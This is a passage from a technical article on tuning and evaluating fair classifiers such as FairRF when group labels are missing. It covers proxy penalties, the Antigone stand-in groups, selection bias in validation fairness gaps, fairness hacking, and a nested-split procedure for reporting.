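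If the labels are biased, a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably show that a fairness method has made predictions worse. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, point out that removing bias from a model's predictions lowers their agreement with biased labels. Some of the two points of accuracy that FairRF lost on COMPAS might reflect this effect. To separate it from a real loss of accuracy, they use a data set of 856 school pupils that records both people's predictions of each pupil's results and the actual results. A developer can train on the biased predictions and test on the actual results.

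Better data for testing FairRF already exist. Adult comes from the 1994 census, and its $50,000 cut-off is arbitrary. Chai and colleagues cite research showing that moving the cut-off can by itself make a classifier fairer. *ABCFair* includes five newer tasks from US census surveys, with between 620,000 and 3.2 million records each, and measures both average scores and decisions. It also covers attributes with more than two groups and combinations of attributes such as race and sex, neither of which appears in the FairRF experiments. Defrance and colleagues tested ten fairness methods on these tasks, but not FairRF.

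## Choosing the trade-off when group labels are missing

FairRF learns how to divide the penalty among the proxy features, but the developer still has to choose the penalty strength $\eta$ and the spread parameter $\beta$. Neither can be learned in training, because setting both to zero would lower the objective.

Zhao and colleagues chose both settings by grid search on the validation set. In the case study that produced their published weights, they aimed for fairness "without significant drop in accuracy". They don't define a significant drop or say how they measured fairness on the validation set. Accuracy requires only the true labels $y$, which any validation set contains, but both of their fairness measures require the sensitive attribute $S$.

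The simplest explanation is that FairRF's settings were chosen using the group labels, which all three data sets include. If so, FairRF avoids sensitive attributes only during training, and the published results show how well it performs when it is tuned with group labels. Some other measure may have been used, but probably not accuracy alone. On Adult, the chosen settings lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas a search for the most accurate model would normally select the weakest penalty on the grid.

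Other papers state their rules more fully. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) discards every model whose validation accuracy is below 95% of the ordinary model's, then picks the one with the smallest average of two group gaps. On Adult, the plain network's accuracy is 0.856, so the cutoff would be 0.813 and FairRF would pass with 0.832. A developer without group labels could apply this cutoff but couldn't calculate the group gaps. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) scores each model on its accuracy and demographic parity gap at 50 levels of permitted unfairness, which also requires group labels.

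The search may also need to cover settings other than $\eta$ and $\beta$. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that the choice of optimiser (the variant of gradient descent) consistently affected the balance between fairness and accuracy in image models. Batch size and model depth had weaker or less consistent effects.

### Tuning on accuracy alone

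ARL, which gives more weight to people for whom the classifier makes many errors, doesn't use group labels even for tuning. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* uses the settings with the highest overall AUC. This is reasonable for ARL because reducing errors where they are most common can also improve overall performance. Its AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.907 on Adult and from 0.813 to 0.823 on LSAC. FairRF's penalty usually lowers accuracy, so the same rule would tend to choose the smallest $\eta$ available.

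Accuracy can be a poor guide even for methods closer to ARL. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, which trains one model and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In one test, models predicted whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, had blond hair. The researchers divided people into four groups by sex and hair colour, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate. Blond men are rare in these data, and the ordinary model was right about only 47.2% of them.

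When the researchers tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 81.1%. When they tuned it for average accuracy, that figure fell to 40.6%, which is worse than the ordinary model. Two other methods that train without group labels also fell, from 77.2% to 24.4% and from 64.4% to 36.1%. All three methods therefore needed group labels for validation, even though they didn't use them for training.

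Accuracy is more useful as a limit. A developer could choose the largest $\eta$ that lowers validation accuracy by at most one point. That prevents a large loss of accuracy but doesn't show whether fairness has improved. In the 2023 re-run on COMPAS, FairRF lost about a point of accuracy and neither gap noticeably changed. A limit on accuracy loss doesn't help much with choosing $\beta$ either. On Adult, learned and equal weights differed by only one point of accuracy, but the equal opportunity gap was more than twice as large with equal weights.

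### Tuning on the proxy penalties

The developer can also calculate the penalties $R_j$ on the validation set, since they don't involve $S$. Their unweighted average is a better score than the weighted sum $\sum_j\lambda_jR_j$, because a smaller $\beta$ lowers the weighted sum even if the predictions stay the same.

A second problem is that a model can get a low penalty by being useless, for example by giving everyone the same score. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) warns that choosing the penalty strength based on fairness alone can select such trivial models, even when the fairness measure uses the true groups. Requiring a minimum accuracy rules out the worst of them. Replacing covariances with correlations also stops a model from lowering its penalty just by making less confident predictions.

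Even with both corrections, the average treats strong and weak proxies alike. Suppose two models of the Adult data are equally accurate, and their predictions have these correlations with three proxies for sex:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship status | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Type of employer | 0 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average of the three | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Implied correlation with sex | 0.17 | 0.09 |

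The last row uses the published correlations of the three proxies with sex, which are 0.58, 0.14 and 0.05. It assumes that the proxies are uncorrelated with each other and that the predictions are linked to sex only through them. For model 1, this gives $0.58\times0.30=0.17$. Model 1 has the lower average penalty, although its predictions are about twice as closely linked to sex. FairRF could well produce a model like model 1, since it gave relationship status no weight on Adult.

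A developer who has estimates of how strongly each proxy is linked to $S$, perhaps from published statistics, could correct this mistake by weighting the validation score by those estimates. But no score based on the listed proxies can reveal a link that runs through other inputs. The imaginary lender's model that approved 20% of applicants in both districts would get a perfect score, despite a 40-point gap between the groups.

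A developer can partly address this by leaving a trusted proxy out of the penalty and using it only to compare models. If a stronger penalty on the other proxies also weakens the model's link to this one, that is some evidence that the effect carries over to features the penalty doesn't cover. But the model then has no direct penalty on a feature the developer believes is important.

### Labelling a small validation sample

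A developer who can get group labels for a few people, for instance through a voluntary self-test, can measure the gaps directly, but needs to know how many labels are enough.

Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, tested this with a method that needs group labels only for the validation set. FairIF first trains an ordinary model. It then estimates how changing the weight of each training example would affect the error rates of the two groups in the validation set, chooses weights that should make these rates equal, and retrains the model. The researchers repeated the process with half, a quarter and a tenth of the validation set. They used CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and FairFace, where the task is to predict a person's gender from a photograph and the sensitive attribute is race. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the equal opportunity gap in percentage points:

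| Validation data used | FairFace accuracy | FairFace gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 86.7 | 6.1 | 95.4 | 49.8 |
| 100% | 86.6 | 1.1 | 95.4 | 31.5 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 39.8 |
| 25% | 86.9 | 1.3 | 95.3 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 85.5 | 3.0 | 93.2 | 47.5 |

With a tenth of the data, FairIF still halved the gap on FairFace but left it almost unchanged on CelebA, where it also lowered accuracy by more than two points. A quarter of the data gave smaller gaps than half did on both data sets, which suggests that chance considerably affects the individual figures.

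The size of the smallest group probably explains much of the trouble on CelebA. The validation set has 19,867 photographs, but only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, and only 6% of those are men. A tenth of the validation set would therefore contain about 18 blond men. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) reports that the smallest group had only seven examples in a validation set cut to 5% of its original size. A developer should therefore count the labels in the smallest relevant group. For equal opportunity, that count should include only people with positive true labels.

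FairIF also uses the validation labels to set the training weights, so its results don't show how many labels tuning alone requires. *Just Train Twice* is closer to FairRF's situation because it uses the labels only to choose settings. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 photographs, worked as well as all of it. On Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with all 1,199 validation images and 86.9% with 119, but dropped to 76.0% with about 60.

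*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) found a gentler decline on Waterbirds for a different method, from 89.8% with group labels for the full validation set to 86.2% with labels for 5% of it. But tuning on the small labelled samples gave worse results than tuning on the full validation set without group labels, so a few group labels aren't necessarily better than a good criterion that needs none.

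In all of these image experiments, an ordinary model fails badly for one group, which makes a good setting easy to recognise. FairRF's gaps are smaller. If the lender labelled 200 applicants from each group, the 95% margin of error on its 18-point gap in approval rates would be about ±10 points. Comparing two models on the same 400 people is more precise because the models agree about most of them, but 400 people would still be too few to distinguish between two settings whose gaps differ by a point or two.

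### Using the model's own mistakes as groups

When no group labels are available, a developer can estimate them, for example by training a second model to predict $S$ on people from another source whose group is known. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* found that a classifier trained to be fair to predicted groups has a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than one trained with the true groups. The trade-off improved when the researchers applied the fairness constraint only to people whose group the second model predicted with confidence. Measuring the gaps only among those people could also help with tuning. But the researchers still assume that a small sample with both true labels and group labels is available to measure the final classifier's unfairness.

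Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, propose Antigone, a method that needs no group labels. A model that treats one group worse will usually make more mistakes about that group, so Antigone uses the people an ordinary classifier gets wrong as a stand-in for the disadvantaged group, and the people it gets right as a stand-in for the advantaged one. In their CelebA example, men were 4% of the blond people the model classified correctly and 65% of those it got wrong.

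Antigone has three steps:

1. Train many ordinary classifiers with different settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. Each one divides the validation set into correctly and wrongly classified people.
2. Calculate the average feature values of the two sets, and keep the classifier for which these averages are furthest apart.
3. Train the fairness method with many settings, measure the gap between the two stand-in groups for each, and choose the model with the smallest gap within a chosen range of accuracy.

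The second step is necessary because the stand-in groups are mixtures. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the correctly classified set that really belongs to the disadvantaged group, and $\beta$ the share of the wrongly classified set that really belongs to the advantaged group. (This $\beta$ is not the spread parameter.) If the two true groups have average feature values $m_1$ and $m_0$, and each mixture draws its members at random from them, the averages of the stand-in groups differ by

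$$[(1-\alpha)m_1+\alpha m_0]-[\beta m_1+(1-\beta)m_0]=(1-\alpha-\beta)(m_1-m_0)$$

The distance between the true groups is fixed, so the classifier with the largest measured distance has the purest stand-in groups, provided they are purer than a random split. Veldanda and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds with 900 combinations of settings. The measured distance correlated with $1-\alpha-\beta$ at 0.90 for waterbirds and 0.95 for landbirds.

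The same algebra applies to rates of positive decisions, a result that Veldanda and colleagues take from earlier research:

$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, and a lender approves 64% of the advantaged group and 46% of the disadvantaged group. The approval rate is $0.8\times64+0.2\times46=60.4\%$ in the first stand-in group and $0.3\times64+0.7\times46=51.4\%$ in the second. The measured gap is 9 points, half the true gap of 18. A second model with a true gap of 6 points would have a measured gap of 3, so the developer would correctly prefer it without knowing either true gap. But the developer couldn't use the stand-in groups to check whether a model's true gap is below some limit, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown.

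A small factor also makes the ranking less reliable. When Veldanda and colleagues made CelebA more balanced, so that men were half of the blond people instead of 5%, the factor for blond people fell from 0.54 to 0.28. At 0.28, an 18-point gap shrinks to 5 points, so the developer needs about 13 times as many people to measure it with the same relative precision.

### Why real mistakes break the formula

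The formula assumes that members of a true group end up in the wrong stand-in group at random. Real classification errors aren't random, because classifiers get the difficult cases wrong.

The original lender shows how much this matters. It approves 48 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 35 of the 50 in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 10 points. If this model also supplies the stand-in groups, the correctly classified repayers are 48 from A and 35 from B, and the wrongly classified ones are 12 from A and 15 from B. Then $\alpha=35/83=0.42$, $\beta=12/27=0.44$, and the formula predicts a measured gap of 1.3 points. But the measured gap is 100 points, because the model approved all the correctly classified repayers and none of the wrongly classified ones.

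A second model might also approve 80% of the repayers in group A and 70% of those in group B, but make mistakes unrelated to the labelling model's. Its measured gap would be 1.3 points. The two models are equally unfair, but Antigone would strongly favour the second. The stand-in gap therefore partly measures how closely a model repeats the labelling model's mistakes.

Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the individual case, and they don't claim that the theoretical guarantee applies to Antigone. To measure the effect, they compared Antigone's labels with artificial ones that satisfy the assumption. When they tuned JTT on CelebA, the artificial labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% at best, against 66.7% with Antigone's. The demographic parity gaps were nearly the same.

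### Results with substitute labels

The main CelebA experiment used Antigone to tune JTT. The ordinary model had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. JTT reached 68.1% with substitute labels and 78.6% with true ones, but these best results come from different ranges of validation accuracy. Comparing the two within the same range gives a clearer picture. In each cell below, the result with substitute labels comes first and the result with true labels second:

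| Validation accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94–95% | 15.0 / 14.9 | 30.1 / 30.4 | 59.0 / 62.1 |
| 92–93% | 11.1 / 11.2 | 20.2 / 16.9 | 68.1 / 72.5 |
| 90–91% | 8.3 / 8.4 | 13.1 / 6.8 | 63.1 / 78.6 |
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 46.4 | 38.7 |

The substitute labels did well when the developer gave up little accuracy. In the lowest accuracy range, they fell more than 15 points behind the true labels on worst-group accuracy. On demographic parity, they matched the true labels in every range, but the parity gap also shrank steadily as accuracy fell, whichever labels the researchers used. The accuracy range may therefore have mattered more than which model was chosen within it. A comparison with models picked at random from each range would settle this.

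The results for ARL on Adult are more relevant to FairRF, because the data are tabular and the sensitive attribute is sex. Tuning ARL for accuracy alone lost most of its potential benefit on these data, leaving worst-group accuracy at 54% to 56%, barely above the ordinary model's 53%. Tuning with Antigone's labels raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 to 11.6 points and lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.6 points. It also reduced the demographic parity gap from 18–19 points to 15–17, which was 69% to 94% of the improvement that true labels gave.

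### How far this applies to FairRF

Nobody has tested Antigone with FairRF. Veldanda and colleagues mention FairRF only as a method that assumes the developer already knows the proxy features. In principle, combining the two methods is simple because Antigone's third step works for any method with adjustable settings. A developer would train FairRF with each pair of $\eta$ and $\beta$ values and compare the gaps between the stand-in groups.

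A demographic parity gap can exist even when a model makes mistakes about both groups equally often. The imaginary lender is wrong about 28 of the 100 people in group A and 26 of the 100 in group B, counting both approved defaulters and rejected repayers. Both stand-in groups are therefore about half A and half B, and the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ is −0.03. Even if the formula held exactly, the 18-point gap in approval rates would appear as a gap of about half a point in the wrong direction. Biased labels can have the same effect, because a model that reproduces them makes few recorded mistakes about the people they disadvantage.

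FairRF is also particularly susceptible to Antigone's tendency to favour models whose mistakes differ from the labelling model's. FairRF starts by training an ordinary classifier, so with a small $\eta$ the final model probably repeats most of the labelling model's mistakes. A larger $\eta$ changes more decisions and would reduce the stand-in gap even if the changes didn't help the disadvantaged group. Antigone might therefore select too strong a penalty.

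Finally, nothing ensures that the stand-in groups reflect the attribute the developer cares about. Sex was the intended attribute in Veldanda and colleagues' CelebA experiments, but worst-group accuracy across age groups rose from 78.1% to 86.2%. This is welcome if the goal is to help anyone the model treats badly, but a developer who wants fairness by sex can't tell which attribute the chosen settings have helped most.

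Since each label-free measure has different weaknesses, a developer could use them together to narrow the choice and save any real group labels for the final comparison. The developer could first drop models below a minimum accuracy, then use the individual proxy penalties to see which of the rest still follow a strong proxy such as relationship status. The labelled sample could then be used to compare three or four models instead of all 25 combinations in Zhao and colleagues' grid for Adult. Comparing fewer models also makes it less likely that a setting scores best by luck.

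## Why fairness gaps tuned on validation data look too small

Suppose the lender knows the true group of everyone in its validation set and can measure each model's equal opportunity gap directly. The smallest gap it finds will still usually be an underestimate, because a setting can produce the smallest gap by making the model fairer or through chance in who is in the validation set.

### The luckiest of 25 settings

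The lender trains FairRF with five values of $\eta$ and five of $\beta$, which gives 25 models. To isolate the effect of luck, assume that all 25 have a true equal opportunity gap of 0.10, so it makes no difference which one the lender picks. The validation set contains 800 people from group A and 200 from group B who would repay, and each model approves about 60% of them. The standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

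$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{800}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{200}}=\sqrt{0.0003+0.0012}=0.039$$

Most of this comes from the smaller group. Even with unlimited data on group A, the standard error would be 0.035.

If the 25 errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.024, which is 1.97 standard errors below the true gap of 0.10. Gaps are absolute values, so a few negative results turn positive, which raises the average to 0.027. The lender would therefore report roughly a quarter of the gap that new applicants would face.

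A bigger search makes the reported gap look even smaller. With 100 settings, the smallest gap would average about 0.01. The real gains from searching become tiny much sooner. Firms can retrain a model many times and keep the least discriminatory version that is accurate enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied when firms can reasonably stop in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

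In practice the errors aren't independent, because the lender measures all 25 models on the same people. If group B's 200 repayers happen to be unusually easy to recognise, every model looks fairer than it is, and this shared luck doesn't help any one setting win. Only the luck that differs between models does. For two models that each approve 60% of the repayers and disagree about a share $d$ of them, the correlation between their errors is $1-d/0.48$. If every pair of settings disagreed equally often, the results would be:

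| Repayers on whom two settings disagree | Correlation of their errors | Average gap of the best-looking setting |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 24% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Neighbouring settings on a grid often produce similar models, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. But the gaps still share an error, which has a standard deviation of 0.035 at a correlation of 0.8. This error can push all 25 gaps up or down together, and the lender can't detect it by comparing them.

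In practice, penalty settings also differ in their true fairness gaps, so the one that tuning selects is usually fairer than the average setting, though less fair than it looks on the validation data.

The lender would need about 4,800 repayers from each group to bring the standard error down to 0.01, since $2\times0.24/4800=0.0001$. Few public data sets have close to that many. A fifth of Adult, the share that Zhao and colleagues used for validation, contains roughly 330 high-earning women and 1,900 high-earning men. If a model recognised about 60% of them, the standard error of its equal opportunity gap would be 0.029, which is larger than the 0.021 improvement in that gap reported for FairRF on Adult. Comparing two models on the same people reduces the noise, as does using average scores instead of decisions, but the improvement is still small relative to the noise. Accuracy is measured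 on all 9,000 people and has a standard error of about 0.004, so small differences in accuracy are more reliable than equally small differences in the gap.

Without selection, chance makes the gaps of very fair models look too large. A model with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of 0.03 on the lender's 1,000 repayers, because chance errors in either direction count as unfairness. Reporting the gap with its sign avoids this.

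### Validation and test results on COMPAS

Ordinary tuning for accuracy has a milder form of the same problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases the selected setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

For fairness, some of the clearest evidence comes from Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*. They trained about 40,000 models on four data sets. Some of their search methods chose models by a combination of predictive performance and fairness, while others ignored fairness. On COMPAS, they set each model's cut-off on the validation data so that it wrongly flagged 2% of the people who did not reoffend. Their fairness score is the lowest racial group's rate of such mistakes divided by the highest group's, so 100% means equal rates. A follow-up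 by the same group, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), raised the 2% to 10%. Each figure averages 15 runs, with the validation score first and the test score second:

| Search method | Considers fairness | 2% wrongly flagged | 10% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairband, automatic balance | Yes | 97.0 → 41.6 | 95.8 → 90.0 |
| Fairband, equal balance | Yes | 96.0 → 42.7 | 95.5 → 80.7 |
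| Random search, equal balance | Yes | 77.2 → 40.7 | 77.4 → 67.8 |
| Hyperband | No | 17.7 → 24.1 | 45.4 → 51.2 |
| Random search | No | 29.0 → 25.8 | 43.8 → 43.4 |

The score fell sharply only for the methods that had used it to choose a model, as would be expected if the chosen models had scored well partly by luck. Tuning for fairness still helped, since those methods scored higher on the test data than the others, but the benefit was far smaller than it appeared on the validation data.

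Cruz and colleagues blame the small size of COMPAS and the strict cut-off. Suppose a validation set has 500 people in each of two groups who did not reoffend. At a 2% false positive rate, a fair model wrongly flags about ten in each group. If one mistake moves from one group to the other, the counts become 9 and 11, and the score drops from 100% to 82%. At a 10% rate, the same change gives 49 and 51, and the score only drops to 96%.

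Some of the drop at 2% would have occurred even without selection. With about ten mistakes per group, a perfectly fair model would average a ratio of only about 70% on new data, since any random difference between groups lowers the ratio. Much of the drop from 97.0 to 41.6 remains unexplained.

Results on the larger data sets were mixed. On Adult, automatic Fairband's score fell only from 95.6 on validation data to 93.9 on test data in the first study. On bank-fraud data with over 500,000 applications, its score rose from 69.7 to 74.9, but so did the scores of methods that ignored fairness, so the test portion was probably easier. On a data set of school funding requests, about as large as Adult, its score fell from 97.9 to 87.3 while the scores of methods that ignored fairness rose.

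### Penalties that a network can memorise

A developer with group labels might try to rely less on tuning by penalising the fairness gap directly during training. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that large networks can satisfy such a penalty on the training data without becoming fairer on unseen data.

In one experiment, a network was trained on four fifths of a set of 223,413 chest X-rays to detect five conditions. The gap is the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five. The researchers tried penalties on differences in loss, in error rates ("equalised odds") and in rates of positive predictions ("disparate impact"), applying each to either the training images or the validation images.

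| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss, on validation images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

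Their explanation is that the network fits its training images almost perfectly. It makes almost no mistakes on them for either sex, so a penalty on differences in mistakes has nothing to correct. Moving the penalty to the validation images didn't help, which they attribute to the network overfitting those too. Only the equal-loss penalty on the training images reduced the test gap, and for one condition that model's performance differed more between age groups than before.

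The test gaps are weak evidence of harm, because the test set has only 234 images. Radiologists also labelled that set specially, so it may differ from the rest of the data in other ways. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, the gap was 0.005 to 0.011 with the three penalties on training images and 0.007 with no penalty. It is safer to conclude that the penalties had very little effect.

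FairRF is less prone to this failure. If a network memorised every training label, a penalty on differences in error rates would fall to zero, but each $R_j$ would equal the size of the covariance between the feature and the labels, which is usually well above zero. A flexible network could still lower $R_j$ by adjusting the scores of individual people it has memorised from the training set. The developer can check for this without group labels by comparing each feature's average penalty on the training and validation sets.

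The second experiment, on face recognition, shows how a badly chosen split can hide the problem. The ordinary network recognised women less accurately than men, so the researchers trained a network on photographs of celebrities and made it separate women's faces from one another more strongly. The accuracy gap shrank from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on the validation set but grew from 4.2 to 8.1 on the test set. The validation set contained new photographs of the people in the training set, while the test set contained photographs of other people. The network had become better at telling apart the women in its training photographs. A lender would make a similar mistake if it put one application from a returning customer in the training set and another in the validation set.

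### A development set inside the training loop

Some methods adjust the strength of the fairness penalty during training, using the gap on held-out data. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a speech model to recognise emotions in English, Japanese and German recordings. It penalises the square of the largest difference in loss between male and female speakers within any one language. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero. Each evaluation updates it using $\Delta_{dev}$, the gap on the development (validation) set, with a step size of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.02 and a maximum weight of 10. If the development gap is 0.12, the weight rises by 0.05. Because the development set now affects the model's parameters through $\lambda$, it has become part of the training data, and the gap measured on it is no longer an independent check. Using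 held-out recordings to set the weight is still sensible, because the gap on the training set can be very small when the model has memorised that data.

Each evaluation returns only one number, which limits how closely the model can fit the development set. The model can fit held-out data much more closely when the penalty is applied to them directly, as in the X-ray experiment. But the weight still responds to noise. The English part of the development set has 464 clips of women and 448 of men. If $\Delta_{dev}$ were a difference in accuracy, a perfectly fair model that classifies about 60% of clips correctly would show an average gap of about 0.026 by chance. That is above the tolerance, so the weight would tend to keep rising with no unfairness to correct.

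Pang and colleagues reported their final results on a separate test set of 3,000 clips. The performance measure is a weighted F1 score, and the gender gap averages four measures, in percentage points:

| Penalty weight | F1, speech only | Gender gap, speech only | F1, speech and transcript | Gender gap, speech and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 4.97 | 56.1 | 3.42 |
| Fixed at 1 | 32.7 | 3.74 | 47.6 | 2.94 |
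| Fixed at 10 | 29.7 | 2.47 | 30.9 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 51.4 | 4.34 | 57.7 | 3.53 |

The adaptive weight avoided the large performance loss that fixed weights caused, but it did little to improve fairness. With transcripts, the gap was slightly larger than without any penalty. A gap in accuracy between two groups of 1,500 clips has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the changes of 0.1 and 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

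A developer could adjust FairRF's $\eta$ in the same way. The labelled data used for feedback would then count as training data, so the developer would need labelled data from a second set of people for choosing the tolerance and step size, and from a third set for the final measurement.

### A fairness test that runs once

A separate test set solves the problem only if the developer doesn't keep reusing it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into its method, FRG. FRG converts people's records into numerical summaries that other developers can use to make predictions, and aims to keep the demographic parity gap of any such predictions below a chosen limit.

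FRG uses one part of the data to search for a candidate. Because the search evaluates many candidates on the same people, Luo and colleagues expect it to overestimate the candidates' fairness, so they widen its safety margin. They then train an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the winning candidate's summaries, which approximates the largest parity gap that another developer's model could have. FRG measures the adversary's gap on people not used in the search. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap is below the limit, FRG returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't test another candidate.

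It stops there because with repeated attempts, an unfair model would probably pass the test by chance. If each unfair model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 25 passes is $1-0.9^{25}=93\%$, assuming independent results.

Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each of three data sets, including Adult. FRG met the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, and nearly always returned a solution. Four rival methods met the limit on the validation data used to tune them, but often broke it on the test data.

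The lender could use the same kind of test for one finished classifier, without the adversary. Suppose it wants 90% confidence that the equal opportunity gap is at most 0.05. The upper end of Luo and colleagues' interval lies 1.645 standard errors above the measured gap. With 800 repayers in one group and 200 in the other, that margin is 0.064, so the lender's model would fail even with a measured gap of zero. With 4,800 repayers per group, the margin would be 0.016, and a measured gap of up to 0.033 would pass. The lender should do this calculation before training anything, because otherwise it may use up its test data on a test that no model can pass.

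### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A developer can also make a model look fairer by changing how they measure fairness. The original lender has a demographic parity gap of 0.18 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.10, and could publish only the second. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report only the statistically significant results. It covers both switching between fairness measures and exploiting the choices within a single measure.

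Design choices can change the measured fairness gap even when the fairness measure stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used US census data to predict who has public health insurance. They trained a model for each of 61,440 combinations of ordinary design choices, such as how to group ages or where to set the cut-off. Their fairness measure was the larger of two differences between racial groups, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate, so it ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (the worst possible).

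They then scored each model in 28 ways, using the same measure each time. They compared the racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one group, kept or excluded small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under the most favourable one.

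Very small groups probably explain much of that range. When the groups are kept separate, the measure takes the largest difference between any two, and the smallest group was only about 0.01% of the data. A group of a few people can easily have an error rate of 0 or 1. Merging the minorities removes this noise but can also hide a real disparity. A developer therefore needs to choose the groups before seeing any scores and publish the number of people in each.

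Developers can understate fairness gaps without bad intentions. The Data Science Institute (2022) at Columbia University described a project on "d-hacking", in which a developer searches many accurate models for the one that looks least discriminatory on the available data. The researchers expected that the selected model could discriminate more than other models on new data, so the search could increase discrimination. The resulting paper, *D-Hacking* by Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), demonstrates the practice, analyses how US discrimination law and recent AI rules treat it, and recommends ways to prevent it.

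Researchers can make similar mistakes when they compare methods. For *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of an earlier fairness benchmark and found that it tuned the fairness methods on the test set and left the ordinary classifiers that some of them build on at their default settings. Tuning on the test set can make a method look better than it is, because some settings score well there by chance, and leaving the classifiers untuned can give the methods built on them an unnecessarily weak starting point.

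Trade-off curves can hide the same selection. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) plots each method's accuracy and unfairness at many settings and draws a line through the best points. If such points come from test data, the line passes through the luckiest setting at each level of accuracy, so a method with many settings has more chances to look good than one with few. One method in the comparison had no adjustable setting, so it had only one point.

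### When the applicants or the model change

Confidence intervals account for sampling error, but they assume that future applicants come from the same population. The original lender approves 70% of northern and 40% of southern applicants, so its parity gap is 0.30 times the difference between the shares of each group living in the north, or $0.30\times(0.8-0.2)=0.18$. If those shares moved to 90% and 10%, the gap would rise to 0.24 with no change to the model. This shift would not affect the gap of a model that approved applicants at the same rate regardless of district or group.

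The model may change too. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), by Black, Naidu and colleagues, describes an investigation of Upstart's lending model that began in 2020 under an agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators tried many subsets of the input features and found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

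Accuracy and fairness have to be measured on the same people, and the model must not have trained on them. A lender trying to keep up with change might instead measure fairness on recent applicants and accuracy on older ones, whose repayment is already known. To show why this fails, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) uses a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. This useless rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no parity gap on the new data.

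### A procedure for tuning and reporting

With group labels for enough people, a developer can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before training, write down the fairness measure, the groups, the cut-off and the accuracy budget, for example at most one percentage point below the plain model. Choose the grid of $\eta$ and $\beta$ at the same time, and keep it small.
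2. **Set aside the test data.** Put all of a person's records in the same portion. If the model will score future applicants, use the most recent ones for the test. Decide the size of the test set from the number of people in the smallest group that enters the measure. Calculate feature means and standard deviations from the training data only.
3. **Use nested splits.** Divide the remaining data into five parts. Leave out one part, run the whole search on the other four with their own training and validation sets, and measure the winner on the part left out. Do this for each part in turn. With 25 settings, this means training 125 models. The combined result estimates how well the tuning procedure works on people it hasn't seen.
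4. **Choose the final model.** Run the same search once more on all the data outside the test set. If several settings within the accuracy budget have gaps too close to tell apart, take the most accurate of them.
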